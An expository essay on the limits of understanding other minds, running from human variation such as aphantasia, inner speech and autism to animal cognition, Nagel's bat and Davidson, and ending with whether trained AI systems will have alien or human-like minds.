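In 1880 the scientist Francis Galton published a survey that asked people to think of their breakfast table that morning and describe how bright and sharp the picture in their mind's eye was, and whether its colours were natural. According to the Aphantasia Network, the respondents included 100 men, many of them distinguished scientists. Galton had started with scientists he knew because he expected accurate answers, and he was astonished when most of them said they had no mental images at all. They had assumed that people who claimed to have such images "were romancing", as Pearson quotes him in *Life of Francis Galton*. Galton compared them to a colour-blind man who has never discovered that he is colour-blind.

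*Generalizing From One Example* (2009), an essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander that begins with a link to *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, describes a nineteenth-century debate about whether mental images really exist or are only a figure of speech. Alexander was amazed that anyone could doubt them. Alexander explains that people with mental images had assumed that everyone had them, while people without them had assumed that nobody did (reproduced by Econlib, 2012). Alexander's former professor David Berman called this the "typical mind fallacy", the belief that one's own mental structure is everybody's.

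Galton's claim about scientists was probably wrong. *Scientists are not deficient in mental imagery* reports a repeat of his survey in which no scientist completely lacked images and very few had only weak ones. It also argues that Galton's published data never supported the claim. But some people do lack mental images. In 2015 the neurologist Adam Zeman and colleagues described 21 people who had never been able to form them voluntarily, and named the condition aphantasia. Most had found out in their teens or twenties, when they realised that others who talked about "seeing" things in their minds meant it almost literally. Carla Dance and colleagues later surveyed about 1,000 people and found that 3.9 percent had very weak or absent imagery, including 0.8 percent who had none at all.

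These figures come from questionnaires, in which one person might call a faint image "vague" while another with the same image says there is nothing there. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of imagery that don't depend on how people describe it. When one eye is shown red stripes and the other green ones, people see one colour at a time rather than a mixture. Most people who have just imagined the red stripes are more likely to see red first. In 2018 Rebecca Keogh and Joel Pearson found almost no such effect in 15 people who said they had aphantasia.

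Pupils provide another test. Most people's pupils shrink a little when they imagine something bright, as they do in real light. In 2022 Lachlan Kay and colleagues found that this didn't happen in people with aphantasia, although their pupils reacted normally to light they could see. Their pupils also widened, a sign of mental effort, when they tried to imagine four shapes instead of one, so they weren't refusing to try. These tests show that the questionnaires measure something real in groups of people, but they are less reliable for deciding whether a particular person has mental images.

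Aphantasia tests the shared-design claim, because many people who have it can describe their homes or recognise their friends well. They would resemble a counterexample if they did these things with differently organised machinery, but the machinery may be much the same. In 2025 Shuai Chang and colleagues reported that they could tell from activity in the early visual cortex what people with aphantasia were trying to imagine, although the activity did not match the activity when the same people saw the thing. This suggests that some of the process for forming images runs without producing an experience. Nobody has found that people with aphantasia have a distinct set of genes for doing without images, and they may differ only in one step of a process that everyone has.

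### Minds without an inner voice

Similarly, many people hear themselves think in words for much of the day and assume that everyone does. In a 2008 study by Christopher Heavey and Russell Hurlburt, 30 students carried beepers and noted what was in their minds just before each beep. On average, students reported inner speech at about a quarter of the beeps, but some never reported it and one reported it at three-quarters of them.

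In 2024, Johanne Nedergaard and Gary Lupyan tested whether inner speech affects what people can do by comparing 46 adults who reported little of it with 47 who reported a lot. Those with little inner speech were worse at remembering lists of words and at judging whether the names of two pictured objects rhymed. The two groups did about equally well at switching between tasks, although psychologists had thought people did this by silently telling themselves what to do next. Nedergaard and Lupyan proposed the name "anendophasia" for a lack of inner speech, but the people they studied were low scorers on a questionnaire, and many of them had some inner speech.

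Self-reports about inner speech are more doubtful than those about images. Hurlburt has found that people who are certain they think in words sometimes discover, once they start taking notes at random moments, that they rarely do. If people can be wrong about this, a questionnaire will sometimes put them in the wrong group. The answers probably weren't meaningless, since the groups differed in memory and rhyming. But the study couldn't show whether people who report no inner speech lack it or only fail to notice it.

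### Misreading in both directions

Psychologists have usually explained the social difficulties of autistic people as a weakness in understanding other minds. In a well-known test, a doll called Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves, and another doll moves the ball to a box. Children have to say where Sally will look for it. Most children answer correctly by the age of four, but in a 1985 study by Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues, 16 of 20 autistic children failed, although their average mental age was above four.

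The sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, argued in 2012 that this view was incomplete. When an autistic and a non-autistic person misunderstand each other, both have failed to understand the other. Milton called this the "double empathy problem". Each is trying to make sense of someone who experiences the world differently, but non-autistic people rarely notice their own failures because they are in the majority. Autistic people may even understand non-autistic people better than the reverse, because they have to live in a mostly non-autistic society.

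There is good evidence that non-autistic people misread autistic people. In 2016 Elizabeth Sheppard and colleagues filmed autistic and non-autistic people reacting to events such as hearing a joke or receiving a compliment. Non-autistic viewers then guessed what had happened. They were less accurate about the autistic people, although they mostly judged the two groups equally expressive. In a 2017 study by Noah Sasson and colleagues, non-autistic participants saw or heard short clips of autistic and non-autistic people, and were less keen to get to know the autistic people. The difference disappeared when participants only read a transcript, so they were reacting to the autistic people's manner rather than to what they said.

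Milton's idea also suggests that autistic people should communicate well with one another. Catherine Crompton and colleagues tested this in 2020 with a version of telephone. A researcher told a story to the first person in a chain of eight, who told it to the next, and so on. Chains of autistic people kept as many details as chains of non-autistic people. Mixed chains lost details faster, and people in them reported less rapport. The result became standard evidence for the double empathy problem. But the 72 participants formed only nine chains, three of each kind, and one forgetful person near the start of a chain affects everyone after them.

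In 2025 Crompton and colleagues published a much larger study, with 311 people at three sites in Britain and the United States. Autistic chains again passed on information as well as non-autistic ones, but this time so did the mixed chains. People still tended to prefer talking to others of their own kind. The larger study is more trustworthy, so the claim that information gets lost between autistic and non-autistic people is now without its best support. The finding that autistic people pass on information as well as non-autistic people is now stronger.

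Neither study directly tested whether people understood each other's feelings or intentions, which was Milton's main subject. Retelling a story requires attention and memory, but a person can do it well without knowing what the listener thinks. Better evidence would come from experiments like Sheppard's in which autistic people also guess what other autistic people are reacting to. If they do better than non-autistic viewers, that would suggest that having a similar mind helps.

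## Can humans understand the minds of other animals?

If having similar minds helps people understand each other, they should find animals harder to understand the less those animals' minds resemble human ones. Yet people readily attribute thoughts and feelings to animals of every kind, and even to pieces of cardboard.

### Seeing minds in triangles

For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Heider and Simmel made a short film in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap like a door. They asked 34 students to write down what happened. Only one described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even that student once called the large triangle "he". All the others described living things, usually people, though two saw birds. In a typical account, a man has arranged to meet a woman, she arrives with another man, and the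 two men fight.

Heider and Simmel told another 36 students to treat the shapes as people, and 35 of them called the large triangle aggressive, mean or something similar. They traced such judgments to the way the shapes moved. For example, the small triangle and the disc enter and leave together, so viewers took them for allies. When 44 other students watched the film backwards, all but two still interpreted it as human actions, but their stories varied far more, ranging from a jailbreak to Man's struggle with Fate.

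Psychologists call this tendency anthropomorphism, the attribution of human mental states or motives to something that isn't human. Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed in *On seeing human* (2007) that three factors determine how strongly people do it. One is how readily knowledge about humans comes to mind. People know far more about being a person than about being a hamster, so they start from what they know. Young children anthropomorphise animals especially freely, and do so less as they learn more about animals.

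Another factor is the wish to explain and predict. In *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues found that students whose computers often went wrong were more likely to say that the computer seemed to have a mind of its own (a correlation of 0.52). The researchers then gave 32 people descriptions of 30 gadgets, including an alarm clock that either runs away from its owner or jumps on top of them. In the descriptions, the owner could choose what half the gadgets would do, but not what the rest would do. People attributed more of a mind to the unpredictable gadgets. But when told to answer literally on a scale from 1 to 7, they gave these gadgets an average of only 2.02, compared with 1.69 for the others, which suggests that people who talk about a machine as if it had a mind mostly don't believe that it has one.

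The third factor, the wish for company, has less support. *Creating social connection through inferential reproduction* (2008) reported that lonely people anthropomorphise more. *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism* (Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues, 2024) repeated the work on long-term loneliness with 885 Americans and found little or no sign of the link. It did find that people anthropomorphise gadgets more when the gadgets seem harder to control. The replication didn't test short-term loneliness, which the original experiments had also induced in some people.

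These factors have little to do with whether something has a mind. A dog is familiar, unpredictable and good company, so people would describe it in human terms even if it felt nothing. But their readiness to do so is not evidence that it feels nothing.

### Two ways to be wrong

The primatologist Frans de Waal thought that scientists worried too much about anthropomorphism and too little about the opposite error. In *Are we in anthropodenial?* (1997), he coined "anthropodenial" for blindness to the humanlike characteristics of animals, or to the animal-like characteristics of humans. One of his examples is Binti Jua, a gorilla at a zoo near Chicago who picked up a three-year-old boy after he fell into the enclosure, cradled him and carried him to a door. Some scientists suggested that she acted from a confused maternal instinct. De Waal replied that nobody looks for such explanations when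 a person rescues an injured dog, and that a gorilla with her own infant on her back was unlikely to mistake a blond boy in sneakers for a baby gorilla.

De Waal wanted researchers to draw hypotheses from human experience and then test them against what they know about the species. If a chimpanzee seems to give a false alarm to steal food, for instance, a researcher can work out what else it should do if it is really deceiving the others. De Waal didn't recommend trusting first impressions, since a rhesus monkey that bares its teeth looks delighted to a visitor but is signalling submission.

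The traditional safeguard against anthropomorphism is Morgan's canon, which the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan stated in 1894. It forbids explaining an action by a "higher" mental faculty if a "lower" one can explain it. Morgan had watched his dog learn to open a gate by lifting the latch with its head. The dog first did this by accident and gradually learned to repeat it, but a visitor who saw only the finished trick might have supposed that it understood latches. The standard example of this kind of mistake is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. In 1907 Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans stopped tapping when the questioner made a tiny unintended movement, and that he failed when the questioner didn't know the answer.

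In *Against Morgan's Canon*, the philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick says he thinks the field should drop the canon. He points out that it has at least two common readings. On the stricter reading, a researcher who can't decide between two explanations should accept the less sophisticated one. This is hard to defend. Suppose a researcher gives a species a 30 percent chance of understanding cause and effect, and an experiment then produces a result that is equally likely whether or not the species has this understanding. The chance is still 30 percent. A researcher who then concludes that the species doesn't understand has changed their mind without any evidence.

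Defenders often reply that the lower explanation is simpler, but there are several kinds of simplicity. An explanation based only on learned associations may need many assumptions about what the animal has experienced. Morgan himself thought that the simplest explanation would often be the humanlike one, and warned that simplicity doesn't guarantee truth. De Waal appeals to simplicity in evolution. If humans and chimpanzees console victims of a fight in the same way, one ability inherited from a common ancestor requires fewer evolutionary changes than two that evolved separately.

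On the milder reading of the canon, researchers need only withhold belief in the higher explanation until they have ruled out the lower. Fitzpatrick objects that this guards against accepting higher explanations too readily but not against doing the same with lower ones. For decades, many psychologists assumed without much evidence that conditioning explained all animal behaviour. He proposes instead what he calls evidentialism, which is to accept an explanation, higher or lower, only if the evidence favours it over the alternatives. He also cites Karl von Frisch, who spent decades establishing that honeybees tell each other where food is by dancing. A simpler explanation, that the bees followed a scent, was available throughout, and Fitzpatrick suspects that von Frisch would have stopped early if he had obeyed the canon.

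Philosophers have generally thought that Morgan's own argument for the canon was fatally flawed. Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, disagree, although their main aim is to explain the argument rather than defend it or the canon. Morgan assumed that any animal with a higher faculty must also have the lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. If the lower faculty produces all the useful behaviour anyone has seen, there is no evidence of an advantage that could have led the higher one to evolve. The argument is good if both assumptions are true, but each is open to doubt. Even so, more than 70 percent of the 210 animal researchers surveyed by Farrar et al. (2021) called the canon useful, many with reservations.

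Evidentialism seems the better rule, but it requires estimating how likely an animal is to have an ability before anyone tests it. Chimpanzees are closely related to humans, which gives some guidance. Kinship gives much less guidance for crows and octopuses, so they are a harder test of whether people can understand minds unlike their own.

### Crows and jays

Biologists think that crows and apes became clever independently. If their last common ancestor could solve problems like a crow, nearly all its other descendants, from tortoises to hedgehogs, must have lost the ability. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* dates this ancestor, shared by all birds and mammals, to about 324 million years ago. The review describes the abilities of crows and parrots as comparable to a chimpanzee's, though their brains weigh 1 to 25 grams and a chimpanzee's weighs about 400.

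Mammals have a layered cortex, while the corresponding part of a bird's brain, the pallium, consists mostly of clusters of neurons. Anatomists long disagreed about how the two are related. As Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) recounts, Harvey Karten found similar circuits in both and concluded that birds and mammals inherited them from a common ancestor. Luis Puelles compared embryos, found that the structures grow from different regions, and concluded that they evolved separately. Two studies published in 2025 support separate evolution, according to the University of the Basque Country's *Birds Have Developed Complex Brains Independently from Mammals* (2025).

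Bird and mammal brains still have some features in common. *Conscious birds* describes layers and columns like those of the cortex in the sensory areas of the bird pallium, and *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* reports that some bird neurons have patterns of gene activity like those in the deep layers of the cortex. So studying crows is a fair test of whether predictions based on humans hold when the brain's layout is very different, but it can't show what happens when everything about the brain is different.

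Some predictions about animals based on how people think have held up well. A person who remembers leaving fish in the fridge two weeks ago won't go back for it. In 1998 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson tested whether scrub-jays, which hide food, also remember what they hid, where and how long ago. The jays hid worms, which they prefer, and peanuts. After four hours they searched for the worms. After 124 hours, those that had learned that worms rot searched for the peanuts instead. The researchers had removed the food, so the birds couldn't find it by smell.

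*Dimensions of corvid consciousness* describes an experiment by Nathan Emery and Clayton in which jays hid food while another bird watched, then later moved it to new places. Only jays that had themselves stolen food did this, as if they used their own experience as thieves to anticipate theft. That would be the kind of simulation people use on each other, but a sceptic could say that the jays were reacting to the sight of a rival. Thomas Bugnyar and colleagues dealt with part of this objection in 2016, using ravens that had learned to look through a peephole into the next room. When the peephole was open and the ravens heard recorded raven calls behind it, they hid food as hurriedly as when they could see a rival, even though none was visible. The same calls had no such effect when the peephole was shut.

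Other predictions failed. A person who sees meat hanging from a perch on a long string knows at once to pull up the string and hold each loop. New Caledonian crows do this too, but probably by repeating whatever brings the meat visibly closer, not through the same insight. In 2010, Alex Taylor and colleagues passed the string through a hole in a board so that the crows couldn't see the meat while they pulled, and most of the inexperienced crows failed.

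People made a similar mistake about a crow called Betty. In 2002 researchers in Oxford reported that she had bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a small bucket of food. Many people thought she had invented the technique on the spot. In 2016 Christian Rutz and colleagues found that 10 of 18 wild-caught crows bent their twig tools in much the same way. Betty may still have understood what the hook was for, but bending was apparently part of her species' ordinary behaviour, which nobody had known.

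Jays and humans expect different things when they watch magic tricks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* mentions that tricks deceive Eurasian jays, but only one of the three tricks in the 2021 experiment by Elias Garcia-Pelegrin and colleagues did so reliably. It worked by moving a worm too fast to follow. In the other two, the magician pretended to pass the worm from one hand to the other. Human viewers were fooled because they know how people pass things, while the jays, which have no hands, mostly picked the hand that held the worm.

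The predictions based on humans that held were about what the birds would want and keep track of, while those that failed were mostly about how the birds did it. We would expect roughly this pattern if crows and apes evolved different mechanisms for similar problems, though researchers chose the experiments partly because they resembled human situations. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* criticises the related habit of treating the mammalian neocortex, the bird pallium and certain lobes of the octopus brain as versions of one general-purpose organ for thinking.

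### Octopuses

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived more than 500 million years ago and was probably a small worm with a very simple nervous system. An octopus has about 500 million neurons, and roughly two-thirds of them are in its arms.

Emory University's *A Snapshot of Scientific Thought on Emotions in Animals* (2024) reports that 72 of 100 researchers attributed emotions to octopuses and their relatives. This is weak evidence, since most of the researchers studied other animals and nearly half were graduate students. Robyn Crook obtained more direct evidence in 2021. Octopuses injected with acid in one arm picked at the injected skin with their beaks and later avoided the chamber where they had felt the acid's effects, even if they had preferred it before. When Crook numbed the arm, they came to prefer the chamber where she had numbed it. Uninjured octopuses showed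 no such preference. A person with a painful arm would act similarly, and a simple reflex can't easily explain why an animal later avoids a place.

Octopus arms work differently from human arms. A human arm can no longer reach for anything if the nerves connecting it to the brain are cut. In 2001 Germán Sumbre and colleagues disconnected octopus arms from the brain and stimulated them with touch or a weak electric current. The arms extended almost as they do in intact octopuses. The octopus brain can apparently send a general command while the nerves in the arm control the details of the movement.

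Information passes both ways between an octopus's brain and its arms, at least when a task requires it. This casts doubt on the idea that the brain has little knowledge of its arms, and on popular accounts, which often say that an octopus has nine brains or that its arms act on their own. In 2011, Tamar Gutnick and colleagues gave octopuses a transparent maze that admitted only one arm. The food was in one of three visible compartments, and the route led out of the water so that the arm couldn't follow a chemical trail. Most of the octopuses learned to steer an arm to the right compartment by sight. In later experiments with an opaque maze, most learned to choose a direction by what the arm felt.

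An octopus arm can bend anywhere, but Sumbre and colleagues found that an octopus bringing food to its mouth stiffens the arm into segments, with bends where a person has a wrist and an elbow. The resemblance presumably exists because this is a good way for any long limb to bring something to a mouth, just as people everywhere throw spears pointed end first because that works.

People have also made errors about the octopus's senses. People can tell a full tin from an empty one by lifting it. In 1961 Martin Wells tried to train octopuses to distinguish objects by weight and failed, although their muscles adjusted to the load. Octopuses seem unable to use the signals behind this adjustment for learning. Most octopuses also have only one kind of light-sensitive pigment in their eyes, and in tests by John Messenger and colleagues, octopuses failed to distinguish colours of equal brightness.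 A human observer would assume they can see colour because they match the colour of rocks and seaweed so well. How they do this is still not fully clear.

None of these experiments shows whether an octopus is one subject of experience or several. People assume that one body has one point of view because theirs does. An arm that can reach without a brain weakens that assumption. The steering experiments show that the octopus's parts can cooperate, but separate subjects can also cooperate, as the members of a rowing crew do. An experiment that would settle the question is hard to imagine, and some philosophers think that no experiment can answer questions about animal experience.

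### What is it like to be a bat?

Thomas Nagel's *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974) gives the best-known argument for such a limit, in roughly five steps.

1. Bats have experiences, so there is something it is like to be a bat.
2. Bats perceive much of their world by echolocation, which works unlike any human sense. There is no reason to think that it feels like anything people can experience.
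3. People imagine other experiences by rearranging their own. Someone who imagines hanging upside down and catching insects by mouth learns what it would be like for a human to behave like a bat, when the question was what it is like for the bat.
4. Science can't supply what imagination lacks. It becomes more objective by leaving particular points of view behind, but what an experience is like depends on a point of view.
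5. So there are facts about bats that people can't know, and perhaps can't even form the concepts to state.

Few people dispute that bats have experiences. The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which many scientists and philosophers signed in 2024, states that strong scientific evidence supports conscious experience in mammals and birds. One exception is the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who argues that the human concept of consciousness doesn't clearly apply to other animals, so there may be no fact about bats' experiences that humans fail to know.

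Echolocation is less foreign to human senses than it seems, because some blind people can do it. They click their tongues and judge the position, size and sometimes the material of objects from the echoes. In 2011 Lore Thaler and colleagues scanned two of them and found that early visual cortex responded more to recordings with echoes than to ones without. Sighted volunteers can learn the skill in about ten weeks. Nagel knew that some blind people did this, and suggested that someone who knew what it was like might be able to imagine roughly what a bat's sonar is like. But most bat calls are too high for people to hear, and bats can use them to catch moths in the dark. Human echolocation brings people closer to imagining a bat's experience, though nobody can say by how much.

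David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow argued that knowing what an experience is like is an ability to remember, recognise and imagine it, rather than knowledge of a fact. On their view, someone who has never tasted durian lacks an ability, like someone who has never learned to ride a bicycle, but isn't missing any fact. If they are right, people lack some abilities that bats have, which is no more mysterious than being unable to fly. Critics answer that a person who tastes durian for the first time seems to find something out, and could have guessed wrong beforehand.

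In 1993, Kathleen Akins replied to the claim about science by arguing that nobody can say in advance what a detailed account of a bat's brain would reveal about its point of view. The account might show, for example, which differences between echoes a bat can notice. Nagel had left room for some of this by proposing to look for an "objective phenomenology", a way to describe the structure of an experience to those who can't have it.

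Even if Nagel's argument succeeds, it doesn't limit how well we can predict what bats do. In 1973 James Simmons trained bats to choose the nearer of two targets, and they could detect a difference of about a centimetre. Sound travels at 343 metres per second and has to go there and back, so the echoes from the two targets arrived about 60 millionths of a second apart. Simmons then removed the targets and played the bats' own calls back to them after a delay. The bats judged these phantom targets about as well as real ones. Simmons could make a bat perceive an object that wasn't there, at a distance he chose, without knowing what perceiving it was like for the bat.

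### A mind that nobody could interpret

Nagel thinks there may be facts about minds that humans can never grasp. Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that the idea of a completely alien way of thinking makes no sense. He starts from how people come to understand a stranger's language. If villagers say a certain word mostly when it rains, a visitor can guess that it means rain, but only by assuming that the villagers usually notice the weather and say what they think. Unless the villagers hold many beliefs that the visitor also considers true, the visitor cannot connect the sounds they make with anything in the world.

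Davidson concluded that interpreters always find a good deal of agreement, because they can't begin without it. Suppose somebody claimed to have found a creature whose thoughts had nothing in common with ours. We could not translate any of its sounds or make sense of any of its movements, so we would have no reason to say that it was speaking or acting at all.

This is convincing as a point about evidence, but Davidson needs a further premise to get from "no grounds for calling it a mind" to "not a mind". The premise is that nothing can be a mind unless humans could in principle recognise it as one. Nagel rejected this premise in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He imagined people who permanently have a mental age of nine. They can't understand the theory of relativity, but others can, and the theory would still be true if those others didn't exist. There could be beings with thoughts that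 we can't understand, just as the nine-year-olds can't understand some of ours. It seems arbitrary to make the existence of such thoughts depend on what humans happen to be able to understand.

The dispute matters less for real animals, since nobody has found one whose behaviour is completely impossible to interpret. We can already make some sense of an octopus that avoids the place where it was hurt. Davidson, however, concluded that creatures without language have no beliefs. *Rational Animals* (1982) discusses a dog that barks up an oak because it saw a cat run that way. Nothing the dog does seems to show whether it believes that the cat is in an oak or in the oldest tree in the garden. Similarly, nobody can say whether one of the scrub-jays thinks of a worm as rotten, as old or only as not worth digging up, but this uncertainty about the wording doesn't make the prediction of what the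 jay will do any worse.

Writers on the other side often quote Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark in the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that "if a lion could talk, we could not understand him". It follows a remark about travellers who master the language of a foreign country and still can't understand its people. Wittgenstein thought that words get their meaning from their part in a way of life, so a dictionary is no use to somebody who shares none of its activities. But lions, like us, eat, sleep, fight and guard their young, and we would surely understand a lion that asked for meat. Daniel Dennett objects that a talking lion would be so unusual that it could tell us little about ordinary lions.

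### Prediction without resemblance

Dennett's intentional stance is also a way to predict what animals will do without assuming that they resemble us. An observer works out what a raven ought to believe, given what it has seen and heard, and what it ought to want, given what ravens need, then predicts that it will do whatever would achieve those aims if the beliefs were true. A raven that hears another raven behind an open peephole ought to believe that a thief may be watching, and it wants to keep its food, so it should hide the food quickly. The prediction would be the same whether the raven had a cortex or a pallium, and whether it felt anxious, felt nothing or felt something no human has felt.

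People who simulate an animal's mind bring in their own tastes, fears and senses unless they remember to set them aside. The intentional stance instead uses facts about the species to work out the animal's beliefs and aims, so its predictions depend on the observer having those facts right. An observer who thinks that a grinning monkey is happy will attribute the wrong beliefs and aims to it, and will then predict the wrong behaviour even if the reasoning is sound.

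It also assumes that the animal acts sensibly. A digger wasp that brings a paralysed cricket to its burrow leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect the burrow, and comes out to drag the cricket inside. In the nineteenth century, Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a short distance away during the inspection. The wasp brought it back to the entrance and inspected the burrow again, and one wasp did this about forty times in a row. A sensible agent would remember that it had just looked. When an animal does not act sensibly, Dennett advises predicting its behaviour from how it works. The wasp follows a fixed routine in which arriving at the entrance sets off an inspection.

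Writers who tell this story often leave out Fabre's finding that wasps from another colony gave up the routine after two or three repetitions and dragged the cricket straight in. *Morgan's ghosts* (2025) reports that Morgan himself, in a later book, marvelled at a digger wasp that used a pebble as a hammer. Even for insects, how far it makes sense to talk of beliefs and aims depends on the species and the task.

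### Which limits can move?

For nearly 150 years, scientists couldn't explain how bats find their way in the dark. In the 1790s Lazzaro Spallanzani found that blinded bats flew as well as sighted ones, and Louis Jurine found that bats with plugged ears crashed into things. Both results were correct, but they made no sense because flying bats seemed silent to human ears. In 1938 Donald Griffin and George Pierce put bats in front of a detector that Pierce had built for very high-pitched sound, and it picked up many calls. Griffin and Robert Galambos then showed that bats also collided with obstacles if they couldn't open their mouths.

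That was a practical limit, and an instrument removed it. Most of the mistakes about crows and octopuses were practical too, because people did not know how wild crows treat twigs or what an octopus's eye contains. Better theories of how senses work have helped as much as instruments, though a theory based on human senses can also mislead. People have three kinds of colour receptor, while mantis shrimps, which are small marine predators, can have twelve. In 2014 Hanne Thoen and colleagues trained some mantis shrimps to choose between coloured lights and found them much worse than people at telling similar colours apart, although a theory based on human vision would predict that they see far more colours. They may identify colours by which receptors respond most, without the fine comparisons between receptors that human vision depends on.

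A limit in principle would remain after every such discovery. A completely uninterpretable mind, the possibility Davidson and Nagel argued about, would be one such limit, but no experiment could reveal it, because a mind that made no interpretable difference to anything would leave no evidence. A better candidate is our inability to know what another creature's experience is like, though this limit is probably only partial. Researchers can map which echoes a bat confuses and which it tells apart, as they can with colours in humans, and so learn how its experiences are related to one another. Similarly, people blind from birth can know how colours are related without having seen them. In 1978 Gloria Marmor found that they judged which colours are alike much as sighted people do, with red closer to orange than to blue, presumably because they had learned this from how other people talk.

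## Does human unity imply that artificial minds will be alien?

Humans share an ancestor with bats, octopuses and petunias, but not with any computer program. Yudkowsky (2008) wrote in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia. His view grew out of his belief in psychological unity, because if common descent makes people alike, a mind without it could be almost anything. He developed this argument over three essays in the summer of 2008.

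1. Humans have much the same mental machinery because they inherit the same complex adaptations, which recombination would break up if they varied.
2. People predict one another by running that machinery themselves, so the method works only on minds that share it.
3. An AI system inherits none of these adaptations.
4. Something can do difficult design work without having feelings. Natural selection does.
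5. So nobody may assume that an AI system has joy, anger or pity just because a person in its place would.

The second premise comes from *Humans in Funny Suits*, whose title refers to television aliens that think like modern Americans whatever their costume. Yudkowsky assumes there that people understand one another by simulation, and argues that they can't simulate an emotion they have never had, just as they can't picture a world with four dimensions of space. He imagines an alien with no sense of humour watching a Marx Brothers film and having no idea why anybody would want to. He thinks it would be wrong to pity the alien, since humans have never "antled", a made-up word for an experience that humans lack.

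That premise is a little too strong, because people also predict others using theories of how they work. Simmons, for example, could fool a bat about distances without knowing what echolocation is like. When people don't share a system's machinery, they can't use their own minds as a shortcut and have to study the system instead.

The fifth step is still sound if it means only that we need evidence to conclude that an artificial mind is like ours. It doesn't support the stronger conclusion that artificial minds will be alien. Common descent makes people alike, but likeness can also arise in other ways. Crows and apes solve some of the same problems with brains that evolved separately. Nobody has genes for reading, yet literate adults process written words in about the same brain region because their similar brains learned similar things. An AI system has no human genes, but it may have learned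 many of the things that people learn.

### A designer without feelings

*The Psychological Unity of Humankind* calls natural selection "the only really alien intelligence on this planet". It produced eyes and wings, yet it has no emotions or facial expressions. Some biologists used to think of it as a considerate planner, and expected animals to breed less when food was short, for the good of the group. In the 1970s Michael Wade bred flour beetles by letting only the smallest colonies found the next generation. The colonies got smaller, but partly because the beetles ate more of one another's eggs and larvae.

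Natural selection shows that good design doesn't require emotions, and anyone who asks what they would do in its place will get wrong answers. But natural selection has no model of the world and makes no plans. Yudkowsky places it outside the space of minds, in a larger space of "optimization processes", meaning anything that reliably steers towards certain outcomes. It therefore can't show what a system that plans and holds conversations would be like. A chess program is a closer example because it looks ahead and can't get nervous, but it can do little besides play chess.

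One commenter on *Humans in Funny Suits* complained that "beware of assuming aliens are like you" is weak advice because it can only make people less certain. Knowing when the mistake is likely would help more. For AI systems, how likely it is depends on how people make them.

### How much does the size of the space matter?

The philosopher Aaron Sloman described minds as points in a space before Yudkowsky did, in *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* (1984). Yampolskiy (2014) recounts in *The Universe of Minds* that Sloman proposed describing this space with the help of several disciplines. He wanted researchers to compare what different systems can do, and how, instead of arguing about which ones deserve to be called minds. He also expected the space to have many breaks, some large and some small, rather than form a smooth scale.

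Yudkowsky's version is a diagram of a large sphere with all of humanity in one tiny dot. He supports it by arguing that about two to the trillionth power designs fit into a trillion bits, and that each is a chance for a statement about all minds to be false. This is a good warning against careless generalisation, but a large number of cases doesn't make a general statement false. For example, none of these designs can contain two trillion bits of random data. One early reader also asked what counts as a mind, and another asked for a reason to believe that this space of possible minds exists at all.

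A bigger problem is that counting the possible designs doesn't show which ones anybody will build. For that, we need the probability that a given training process produces each design:

P(human-like | training) = the sum of P(design | training) over all human-like designs

The share of human-like designs in the whole space doesn't appear in this formula. It would matter only if training picked designs at random.

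Training doesn't pick minds at random, so the rarity of humanlike minds among all possible minds doesn't by itself show that artificial minds will be alien. Written text is similar. There are about 10¹⁴³¹ possible 1,000-character messages made from 26 letters and a space. English carries very roughly one bit of information per character, so perhaps 10³⁰¹ of these would pass as English, and a message picked at random would have about one chance in 10¹¹³⁰ of being readable. Yet nearly every message people write is readable, because they don't choose the characters at random.

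### How developers train a language model

A language model is an AI system first trained to predict text. At its centre is a network of billions of adjustable numbers, or more, which start out random. In the first stage, called pretraining, the network receives a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or part of a word. The penalty is

−log₂(p)

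where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If p was 25 percent, the penalty is 2 bits, and if it was 50 percent, the penalty is 1 bit. A program then changes all the numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. It repeats this over trillions of tokens, mostly written by people.

Nobody programs a psychology into a language model. But a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, so tracking people's feelings probably helps a model predict their words, as Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*.

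After pretraining, the network can continue almost any document in almost any voice. In post-training, developers narrow this to one character, a helpful assistant. People or other AI models rate the network's replies, and developers adjust it to make the highly rated kinds of reply more likely. Developers also give it mathematics and programming problems and reward correct answers.

Rewards for correct answers could make a model less human-like, because they depend on the result and not on how the model reached it. *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?* makes this point on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who leads a research institute concerned with AI risk, argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They say training strengthens whatever patterns work, wherever the patterns came from. For instance, the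 Go program AlphaGo learned first from human games and then by playing against itself. In a 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, it made a move that it estimated only one human player in ten thousand would choose.

### Do human lessons make a human-like mind?

In 2023 the AI researcher Quintin Pope objected to the diagram of the sphere. Real things usually occupy only thin strands of the space of their possible descriptions, with enormous gaps in between, and Pope expects the same of the minds that engineers will build in the near future. Engineers have tried many ways of training AI, and the ones that work best, like the brain, combine a lot of learning by prediction with a little learning from reward. Most of the powerful models also learn from much the same body of human writing.

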